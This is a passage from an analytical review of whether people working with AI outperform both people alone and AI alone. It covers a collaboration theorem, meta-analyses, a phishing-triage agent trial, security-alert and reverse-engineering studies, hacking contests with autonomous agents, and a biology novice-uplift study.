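The experienced clinicians did worse than the inexperienced ones without the rule but better with it, apparently because they relied on it more. Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to override find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones, which means the override condition isn't met. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but noted that nobody had studied this adequately.

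These formulas took only a handful of coded variables, so a clinician often knew something relevant that the formula could not use. But a current language model can read that a patient has a broken leg if the notes mention it. The expert's remaining advantage is knowing facts that never reach the model, such as how the patient looks or what a relative said in the corridor. Vignette trials remove this advantage because the expert and the model read the same text.

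### The no-free-lunch theorem

One way to decide when an expert should override an AI is to have each state how sure they are and let the surer one decide. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that neither this rule nor any other of its kind is safe in every situation.

In their setting, two or more agents, human or machine, must answer a yes-or-no question. Each agent gives a probability that the answer is yes, and each is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the answer is yes. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 75% chance of disease, 75% have it. An agent working alone says yes when its probability is above one half. A collaboration rule turns everyone's probabilities into a yes or a no, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities.

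Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. Even so, they prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same agent, with two exceptions. It may follow another agent who is completely certain, and it may return a fixed answer when the usual agent puts the probability at exactly 50%, which does not affect accuracy.

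In an invented example that follows the method of their proof, a doctor and an AI assess 18 patients for a disease. The example shows how two well-calibrated agents can go wrong together.

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Truth | Answer of the surer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | healthy | ill (wrong) |
| 1 | 1/3 | certain | ill | ill |
| 6 | certain | 3/4 | ill | ill |
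| 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | healthy | ill (wrong) |
| 1 | certain | 1/3 | ill | ill |
| 6 | 3/4 | certain | ill | ill |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives eight patients a 3/4 probability of being ill, and six of them are. Each is right about 15 of the 18 patients when working alone. Following whichever is more confident gives the right answer for only 14, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

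Calibration describes each agent on its own. For example, three in four of the patients to whom an AI gives a 3/4 probability of illness might be ill, but none of those to whom the doctor gives a probability of 1/3. The AI's stated confidence can therefore be accurate on average but misleading when the expert disagrees and has to decide whether to override it.

Someone with records of how the two had judged past patients would notice that a split between 1/3 and 3/4 always meant a healthy patient. Using that pattern would give the right answer for all 18. Peng and colleagues identify this kind of learning as one of two ways around the theorem. The other is independence. If many jurors are each right more often than not, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is more accurate than any one of them. A person and an AI may find the same cases hard, so nobody can guarantee that their mistakes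 are independent.

A person can improve on the AI's answers by overriding it when completely certain it is wrong, much as in the broken-leg example. Being 95% confident is not enough, because people with that confidence may be right far less often in the cases where they disagree with the AI. Peng and colleagues suggest giving either the person or the AI the main responsibility for decisions and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

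The theorem rules out guarantees across all possible situations, but a given rule may work very well in a particular hospital or on a particular kind of image. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions scored by the share of right answers. If the task were to state a probability, scored by its squared distance from the truth, averaging the agents' probabilities would never do worse than the least accurate agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers.

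The theorem also leaves out human error, because it assumes that agents understand their own abilities perfectly. Real experts misjudge their abilities, and they reject good advice for reasons covered in a later section. Since the theorem holds even without these errors, experts cured of every bias would still need to know where the AI goes wrong.

### What the experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives evidence on how often people improve on an AI's answers in practice. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 106 experiments in these papers yielded 370 effect sizes, or comparisons, because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

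To compare tasks scored in different ways, they converted every result to Hedges' g, the standardised difference between two averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the assisted group scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparisons | Number | Assisted against the better of person and AI (95% interval) | Assisted against person alone |
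|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Deciding between options | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creating something open-ended | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |

People gained from the AI in every row, but they usually beat both baselines only when they were stronger than the AI to begin with. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resemble the review in the override condition. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that stronger people do better partly because they are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A second reason is that a stronger AI raises the threshold in the override condition, whatever the person's judgement.

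People working with an AI were more accurate than both people alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons in which people made decisions and the researchers measured accuracy. Nearly 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of the result for any particular task.

The advantage of creative tasks over decision tasks is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks alone is not, and that gain is based on 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that writing a document or making a picture combines parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

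Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, a model classified images, estimated how well a person would classify each one, and passed on those it expected the person to do better. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The model learned from data on where each party was strong, as Peng and colleagues recommend. In another, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on each patient, and the combination reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote without it.

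Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference to whether the team beat both baselines. The no-free-lunch theorem gives some reason to expect this result for confidence, since an average figure does not show how the AI performs on the cases a particular person would dispute.

### Newer systems and the role of feedback

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis are far weaker than current ones. Just over half of the comparisons involved deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Another 107 involved simpler statistical models, and in 65 the "AI" was a simulation whose answers the researchers controlled. The assisted group's shortfall shrank from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to about zero in 2022. The 2023 estimate was 0.11, though its interval runs from −0.21 to 0.44.

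Despite that trend, *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, offers little evidence that the problem is going away. It found a shortfall of −0.35 across 54 experiments with newer systems. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

The newer analysis again found that people gained more when the AI was better than they were. Results were better against both baselines in experiments that divided the work between person and AI. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the 2024 data. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as hypotheses for future experiments.

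Both meta-analyses also found signs that small studies report larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Neither found significant evidence of this pattern in the comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The benefit to experts may therefore be smaller than the published average, and the shortfall against the AI is less likely to result from selective publication.

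Another explanation for the shortfall is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the studies had conditions with this feedback.

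In studies with feedback, people working with an AI had an average g of 0.12 relative to the better of the person and the AI alone, compared with −0.17 in studies without feedback. The evidence for a difference is tentative, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. This fits the theorem, because people could learn from outcomes how the AI's errors relate to their own.

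However, none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with records of individual tasks and found that people gradually came to agree with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. This narrows the assistance gap, but someone who always agrees with the AI can only match its score. To do better than the AI, people must also learn which of its answers are wrong.

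## Security analysts reviewing an AI agent's phishing verdicts

Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing, and analysts then check the reports. Most reported emails are harmless. In a random sample of emails reported by Microsoft's own staff, about 12% were malicious. Microsoft has built an AI agent that labels each reported email malicious or not malicious on its own and writes a short explanation.

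*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether the agent makes analysts faster and more accurate. It reports separately how analysts treated the agent's right and wrong verdicts, so the override condition from the previous section can be applied to real analysts.

### The trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and assigned them at random to three groups.

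- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails the agent had flagged first, along with its verdict and explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

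The Control group is the unaided arm and the Aware group is the assisted arm. The Blind group shows how much of any gain comes from the order of the queue alone.

Each analyst judged 25 emails and could not go back to change an answer. For each email they had a folder with a screenshot, the message's text and code, a list of its links, pictures of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments.

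The emails came from a set of 93, of which expert graders had classified 82 as harmless and 11 as malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly. Bono planted errors to see how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes. He created missed attacks by changing a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attaching an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same type. He created false alarms by giving harmless emails a "malicious" verdict.

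Every queue contained four malicious emails the agent had flagged, 19 harmless emails it had cleared, one planted missed attack and one planted false alarm. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email they identified, because a missed attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm. Those who made an honest attempt received $35 to $85, depending on how they ranked on points and speed combined.

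### The reported gains

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.53 for the Control group. Both results assume the product's "resolve-benign" rule, under which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the ones it flags. In the experiment the Aware group read the whole queue, so Bono calculated the rule's effect by combining their answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

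The 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original 93 emails. An unaided analyst then reads eight or nine emails for each malicious one, while an analyst with the agent reads only malicious ones. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If 20% of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the gain falls to 3.1-fold.

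Aware analysts spent longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they fit his totals for the queue only if they are minutes.) Aware analysts took 50.5 minutes to finish the whole queue and the Control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A manager with too few staff can usefully measure how many malicious emails are found per analyst minute. This measure cannot be used to compare assisted analysts with the agent alone, because the agent alone uses no analyst time.

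### Rebuilding the AI-alone arm

Bono's trial has no AI-alone arm, and he does not present its result as a complementarity failure. But he built the queues so that the agent is right on 23 of every 25 emails, so its score alone is known. The last row below is not in his paper. It averages the analyst accuracy he published for each type of email, weighted by the number of emails of that type.

| Emails in each queue | Agent | Aware analysts | Control analysts |
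|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious, flagged by the agent | right | 88% right | 82% right |
| 19 harmless, cleared by the agent | right | 86% right | 65% right |
| 1 harmless, flagged (planted error) | wrong | 46% right | 52% right |
| 1 malicious, cleared (planted error) | wrong | 54% right | 83% right |
| Whole queue | 92% | 83% | 68% |

On this reconstruction, analysts did about 15.5 points better with the agent than without it (the uplift), but the agent would have done about 8.5 points better still if nobody had changed its verdicts (the assistance gap).

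Almost all the difference comes from false alarms. Of the five malicious emails in a queue, the agent, the Aware analysts and the Control analysts each caught about four. The agent raised one false alarm per queue, compared with 3.2 for the Aware analysts and 7.1 for the Control analysts.

The override condition explains why the Aware analysts did worse than the agent alone. They corrected half of the agent's errors, which is a good rate, but they also changed 14% of its right answers. The rate at which they corrected errors was 3.7 times the rate at which they spoiled right answers. When an agent is right 92% of the time, it must be more than 11.5 times as high for overrides to improve accuracy.

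Aware analysts rejected 19% of the "malicious" verdicts, almost exactly the share that was wrong, but half of the verdicts they rejected were correct. They also rejected 16% of the "not malicious" verdicts, although Bono had told them that only about 5% of those were wrong. Only one in six of these rejections caught an attack.

The pay scheme may explain some of the false alarms. Analysts earn four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so they earn more on average by flagging anything with more than a one-in-five chance of being malicious. This strategy can lower their accuracy, so points make a fairer comparison. Out of a possible 40 points per queue, the agent earns 35, the Aware analysts 33.0 and the Control analysts 29.3. The gap is smaller in points than in accuracy, but the order is the same.

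The headline F1 of 0.93 also reflects an assistance gap, because the analysts worked with an agent that made no errors and would have scored 1.00 alone. Under the resolve-benign rule, these analysts saw only emails that really were malicious, and they wrongly dismissed 12% of them.

### The resolve-benign rule with an imperfect agent

Suppose employees report 100 emails, 20 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 0.8. The agent flags 20 emails, 16 malicious and 4 harmless, and closes the other 80, 4 of which are malicious.

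If analysts treat the flagged emails as the Aware group did, they confirm 14.1 of the 16 attacks and recognise 1.8 of the 4 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.80 to about 0.87, but recall falls from 0.80 to about 0.70. F1 therefore falls from 0.80 to just under 0.78, close to the 0.77 that Bono reports.

Under this rule, analysts' review can lower recall but can't raise it, because they never see the attacks that the agent closes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes another agent that dismisses security alerts it judges harmless and sends the rest to analysts. In a test on 1,247 alerts, it wrongly dismissed 7 of 225 attacks. Even perfect analysts could therefore catch only 97% of attacks, and analysts who confirmed 88% of the attacks they saw would catch about 85%.

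Bono compares the reviewed verdicts with those of unaided analysts, not with the agent's own, and finds that F1 was 48% higher. He concludes that analysts gain productivity without losing protection, but the evidence on missed attacks is too weak to establish this. Average recall was 0.70 with the agent and 0.79 without it. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 points and not statistically significant. Bono had set out to ask whether recall stays within about 3 points of manual work, and a non-significant loss of 4 points does not show that it does.

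#### When the review pays

When analysts review the flagged emails, they miss 1.9 more attacks per 100 emails and raise 1.8 fewer false alarms. If both errors counted equally, these changes would nearly cancel out. But the trial weights a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, so the review loses 7.7 points from the added misses and gains only 1.8 from the avoided false alarms.

If the agent's precision is p, a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs A, the override condition with unequal costs means that reviewing flagged emails pays when

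(1 − p) × 0.46 × A > p × 0.12 × M.

Here 0.46 is the share of false alarms that analysts recognise, and 0.12 is the share of real attacks they dismiss. If M is four times A, the review is worthwhile only when the agent's precision is below about 0.49. If M equals A, the threshold is about 0.79. Both thresholds assume that analysts would treat a less accurate agent's verdicts the same way, which they might not.

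The two shares are estimates from 56 analysts. If their judgements are treated as independent, the review plausibly loses between 1.2 and 2.6 attacks per 100 emails and removes between 1.3 and 2.4 false alarms. It could therefore raise or lower the score if a missed attack and a false alarm count equally, but it lowers the score throughout these ranges if a missed attack counts four times as much.

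The next table uses the same method for other ways of dividing the queue. It applies the trial's percentages to the same 100 emails, with a maximum of 160 points.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 140 |
| Analysts check only flagged emails (resolve-benign) | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 134 |
| Analysts check only cleared emails | 1.8 | 14.6 | 0.69 | 138 |
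| Analysts check everything | 3.8 | 12.8 | 0.66 | 132 |
| Analysts alone | 3.6 | 28.5 | 0.51 | 117 |

Bono defends the resolve-benign rule by arguing that analysts add little when they read emails the agent has cleared. Analysts who could see the agent's reassuring verdict missed 46% of the planted attacks that the agent had missed, while the Control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. Under his scoring weights, checking the cleared emails lowers the score by 2 points, even before counting the time it takes, which supports the rule. But checking the flagged emails lowers the score by more, and the rule still has analysts do that.

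The product has analysts check the emails the AI flags, but checking the ones it clears is more useful if missed attacks do enough harm. Checking cleared emails catches 2.2 more attacks per 100 emails and adds 10.6 false alarms, so it is worthwhile when a missed attack is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. When only 12% of reports are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, a missed attack has to be about nine times as bad. Analysts would also have to read at least four-fifths of the queue, which would remove most of the time savings.

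A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off for security alerts in general. When simulated analysts review 12% of alerts, the system detects 97.1% of attacks, and 12.6% of harmless events lead to false alarms. When they review every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5% because the analysts are assumed to recognise only 90% of real attacks, close to the 88% in Bono's trial. The simulated analysts also reject about 95% of false alarms, whereas the Aware group rejected 46% of the planted ones, so the simulation may make full review look better than it would be in practice.

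### How much weight the trial can bear

Microsoft makes the agent and ran the trial, which Bono completed before the product's general release. His choice of measures suits a company selling an assistant for analysts, but the reconstruction relies instead on the planted errors and the agent's assumed accuracy.

The accuracy figure comes from internal Microsoft measurements that are not published in the paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the agent's perfect result on the 93 real emails. An agent with true precision and recall of 80% would classify that many emails without a mistake only about once in a hundred attempts. The agent may be better than 80%, which would leave analysts with even less to correct, or the 93 emails may have been unusually easy.

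The planted errors are a more serious problem. Bono made the missed attacks from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, so they were no harder to spot than the others. The Control group missed 17% of them and 18% of the ordinary malicious emails. An attack that really fooled the agent would probably look more innocent, and people might miss it more often. But if the agent missed an attack because it lacked a fact that the company's analysts know, people might catch it more often. The trial can't show which is more common.

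The analysts also lacked much of what they normally use. They judged emails from a company they didn't work for, and they couldn't look up the sender's earlier messages or ask the employee what they were expecting. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers who worked inside a security operations centre found that analysts gathered evidence from several systems and relied on local knowledge to decide. The researchers built an AI companion that collects the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst.

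This local knowledge plays the same role as the broken leg in Meehl's example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among analysts' contributions, along with recognising threats unlike those in the AI's training data. The survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical. The Control group judged 35% of ordinary harmless emails to be malicious. Analysts with their own tools and colleagues would probably have raised fewer false alarms, and they might also have corrected more of the agent's errors.

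Bono discarded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Discarding them raises the analysts' averages but leaves the agent's score unchanged.

### An alert study with an AI-alone score

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is one of the few other studies of defensive work that report all three scores. Participants looked at alerts about network traffic and decided what kind of attack, if any, each one showed. Dozens of recorded features could be relevant, such as the number of data packets sent. The AI had learned from simulated analysts which groups of features to examine for each alert. It showed participants the evidence for and against each type of attack but did not give them a verdict.

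| Condition | Accuracy | Uplift | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, with all features | 65.4% | | |
| AI alone | 75.0% | | |
| People shown only the features the AI chose | 86.5% | 21.1 | −11.5 |
| People who could switch between the AI's choice and all features | 65.4% | 0 | 9.6 |

People who saw only the features the AI selected achieved complementarity, meaning they and the AI together did better than either alone. Those who could also bring up all the features showed no such gain. Participants said afterwards that on ambiguous alerts the selected features and the full set supported different verdicts, and some followed the AI while others trusted their own reading.

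The study is too small to settle much. It had 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, and each judged four alerts per condition. The AI's 75% is nine right answers out of 12, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 43% to 95%. Singh and colleagues found a significant difference between people with the AI's selection and people alone, but did not compare people with the AI's selection to the AI alone. The switching condition always came last and used a fixed set of alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts could explain its poor result. The researchers chose half the alerts because they were difficult, so the AI's score does not show how it performs on ordinary traffic.

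Even so, this design divided the work between the AI and the person, unlike the phishing trial, and that difference could matter. The AI chose the evidence and the person made the classification. The more successful experiments in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also divided the work.

### Studies with an arm missing

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests an agent that investigates security incidents by itself. The agent recognised 461 of 475 real incidents (97.1%) and dismissed 73.4% of 319 false ones. The paper says experienced analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of real incidents and dismiss 70% to 80% of false ones, but these figures come from general operational data, not the same incidents. It does not measure how well analysts would do with the agent's help.

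In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Biolo, Tezza and colleagues compare people repairing vulnerable software with and without a language model. In their pilot, eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs under each condition. Eight of the 16 repairs made with the model passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the 16 made without it. The main study, with 60 freelance developers, is still to come. Neither the pilot nor the planned study tests the model working alone.

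A fuller comparison is possible for software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone. Analysts do this to understand malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 experts and 24 novices to analyse two puzzle programs, RPC and Secrets. Each person could use a language model on one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers scored written explanations against a checklist and divided the score by the time taken.

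Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with the model, which brought them level with the experts, who gained little from it. The models correctly named functions that implement well-known algorithms 85% of the time, against 66% for people, but had no significant advantage on other functions. This may explain why novices gained more, since experts can already recognise standard algorithms.

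Basque and colleagues did not test AI alone, but a team with several of the same researchers later ran nine models on the same two programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts and used almost the same checklist, worth seven points. The row for all 48 people is an average calculated from the scores they publish for three groups.

| | RPC | Secrets |
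|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| All 48 people | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The three best models scored about as well as the ten strongest people and far better than the average participant. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the strongest people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

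The differences between these scores are not assistance gaps, because Basque and colleagues' participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than the top three in the table. The table's two older models did no better than the average person on either program. If the participants' models were about as capable as those two, they could have given an expert little help, which would fit the experts' small gain. It is unknown whether experts using GPT-5.5 Pro would match its score when it works alone.

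The human scores also appear to mix assisted and unaided work, because Doria and colleagues rank all 48 people on each program and about half had access to a model for it. Some of the newer models may have seen the programs' source code, which was public before they finished training.

The AI-alone score can depend heavily on the set-up. Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to request pieces of code through the analysis software, and 6.8 when the researchers put a readable reconstruction of the whole program into its prompt.

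## Hacking competitions and biology tasks: players and novices against the models

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles that each hide a short piece of text called the flag. A team earns a puzzle's points by submitting the right flag, and the team with the most points when time runs out wins.

Hacking competitions need no human judge. The contest's server rejects a wrong flag at once and never takes back an accepted one, so a player has almost no way to spoil an AI's right answer by overriding it. A team that uses an AI and still does worse than the AI alone must have failed to get the right answer out of it or never asked.

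### A campus contest with 12 autonomous entrants

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. The contest had 17 challenges written for the event, so their solutions are unlikely to have been in any model's training data. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on its difficulty, 7,700 in total. Of the 95 entrants, 41 joined the study and received an AI chat assistant offering three of Anthropic's Claude models. These players typically ran the commands it suggested on their own machines, and they submitted the flags themselves.

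The researchers gave the same challenges to 12 autonomous configurations, which paired each of the same three models with each of four agents. An agent is a program that lets a model plan, run commands and react to the results without a person. Each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit on every attempt. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

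| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent (built for these contests) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent (built for these contests) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best configuration scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96 in model fees.

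The size of the AI's lead depends on which scores are compared. The published solve rates imply that 43 teams took part and solved an average of 4.3 challenges, about a third as many as the best agent. But the 12 agent configurations solved an average of only 5.6, and just five of them beat the average team. The best human team also outscored the best agent, with between 4,900 and 5,700 points to the agent's 4,900. The best agent was known only after all 12 had finished, so a team choosing one beforehand could have ended up with one of the seven that did worse than the average team.

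The software around the model mattered as much as the model. With Sonnet 4.5, agents solved from 3 to 12 challenges depending on that software. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this range to tools. The two strongest agents could install whatever they needed and run commands directly in a terminal, while the other two were limited to a fixed set of functions. Players had the same models as the agents but had to carry each result back to the chat, while the best agent could try something, read the result and try again until its budget ran out. The tools therefore explain part of the players' shortfall. The chat logs, covered in the next section, suggest that the players' prompts were another cause.

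The contest cannot show how much AI helped the teams because the researchers assigned no team to work without it. But it does show roughly how much people could have added to the best agent, which solved every challenge that any of the 12 configurations solved. Of the five challenges the agent missed, three had no solvers and the other two had only one human team each. Combining the agent's solutions with those of all 43 teams would have raised the total from 12 to 14.

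Tang and colleagues are more optimistic about combining people and agents. They point out that the two often struggled with different challenges. For example, 63% of teams but only 33% of agent configurations solved one cryptography challenge, while 44% of teams and 92% of configurations solved a logic puzzle. These differences suggest that people could add a good deal to a typical agent, but the agent that came second had already solved both challenges.

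Another agent did well against people in a contest run by Hack The Box, a security-training company, and the research group Palisade Research. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers, reports that it solved 19 of 20 challenges and was sixth among all teams after three hours, when they paused it. The paper gives no score for people using the agent, so the result compares it only with rival teams.

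### Pair hacking

Tang and colleagues then asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed. A person could now watch the agent work and step in, which the researchers call "pair hacking". The developers solved two more challenges, worth 800 points. This raised the total to 5,700, more than any human team or autonomous agent had scored.

The result looks like complementarity, because a person and an agent together outscored both the agent alone and every team of people. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents do best in these contests when a person is involved.

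In one of the two rescues, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a graphical display, which its test environment did not have. Someone experienced with this kind of puzzle told it to examine the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look more widely through the code. At least some of this help made up for a poorly equipped test machine, and the agent might have solved the challenge alone on a better one.

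The main weakness of the evidence is that the developers helped only afterwards, on challenges the agent had already missed, so the score could go up but not down. Players in a live contest also know which challenges remain unsolved, but they must decide while the clock runs how long to leave an agent alone and when to interrupt it, and time spent on one challenge is lost to the others. The developers could review complete failed runs before deciding where to help.

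The comparison also had no control in which the agent got the same extra time and money without human help, so nobody knows whether a fourth attempt would have succeeded anyway. The human teams did not get a second chance at the challenges they failed, so their contest scores are a poor comparison for the 5,700 points. The helpers had built the agent, so they knew how it behaved far better than an ordinary user would, and they had a reason to want a good result.

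Pair hacking shows that a few well-placed interventions by a skilled person can turn some failed runs into successes. Measuring how much a person adds would require a trial that randomly assigned challenges to the agent alone or to the agent with a person, with the same time limit and budget for both.

### Teams that chose their own level of autonomy

A larger competition let teams decide how much to leave to the AI. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, analysed contests they had organised within Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), a student-run event with entrants from several regions of the world. In the main track of 2025, teams of up to three people had ten days to solve 16 challenges. The organisers defined three levels of autonomy:

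- **Human in the loop:** people converse with a model, run the tools themselves and share the decisions with it. This is a looser meaning than the usual one, in which a person must approve an AI's output before it takes effect.
- **Autonomous framework:** the team builds or adapts an agent in advance. People may start, stop and watch it, but may not help it solve anything.
- **Hybrid:** people and an agent pass the work back and forth.

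The organisers checked the records and threw out, for example, one supposedly autonomous run in which a person had typed in the main steps of the solution. Each completion rate below is the average number of solved challenges divided by 16.

| Level of autonomy | Teams | Average solved | Completion rate | Fewest and most solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 17 | 2.7 | 17% | 1 and 8 |
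| Autonomous framework | 2 | 5.5 | 34% | 5 and 6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 48% | 5 and 9 |

The human-in-the-loop average may be slightly too low. Xi and colleagues also list how many teams solved each challenge, which works out to 3.2 solved challenges per team, or 20%. The order of the three groups is the same with either figure.

In the table, people who worked through a chat appear to have done worse than agents alone, and people who shared the work with an agent appear to have done better. The second comparison involves only five teams. The autonomous teams solved 5 and 6 challenges, and the hybrid teams solved 5, 9 and 9. If the five scores were split at random into a group of two and a group of three, the group of three would lead by at least this much in average score three times in ten.

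The human-in-the-loop group is bigger, but its teams differed from the others in more than their use of AI. Each team chose its own level of autonomy, and building an agent takes engineering skill that many entrants lacked. Teams with that skill probably had more security experience too, so Xi and colleagues say that the higher completion rates are not a causal effect of autonomy. Results also varied within the groups, which supports their caution. The best human-in-the-loop team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team.

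The scoring rules also gave capable teams a strong reason to build an agent, and every team less reason to keep solving challenges than in an ordinary contest. Judges awarded 50% of the marks for creativity, 30% for solved challenges and 20% for the presentation. Teams with autonomous or customised systems could earn up to 25% in bonus credit, even if they solved nothing. If that means 25 marks out of 100, the full bonus was worth as much as solving 13 more challenges of equal weight.

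The table also leaves out every team that solved nothing. Of the 38 teams that took part, 22 solved at least one challenge and submitted the records to prove it. A team that spent ten days on an agent that never worked would not appear in the autonomous row, so the minimum of five may reflect which teams were included more than how reliable agents are.

CSAW has no score for players working without AI either, because its rules counted only flags found with a language model.

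### Biology novices with several models

Unlike the contests, the third comparison has a control group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether language models let untrained people do digital tasks that could matter for the misuse of biology. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, which produces data and evaluations for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

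Ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions in six of the eight task sets. They switched between working with and without models from task to task. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks, and each had models either throughout or not at all. Everyone could search the web. Those with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude, and consult them for hours.

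#### The size of the uplift

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. Adjusted accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% (one right answer for every 19 wrong) to just over 17% (one for every five or so).

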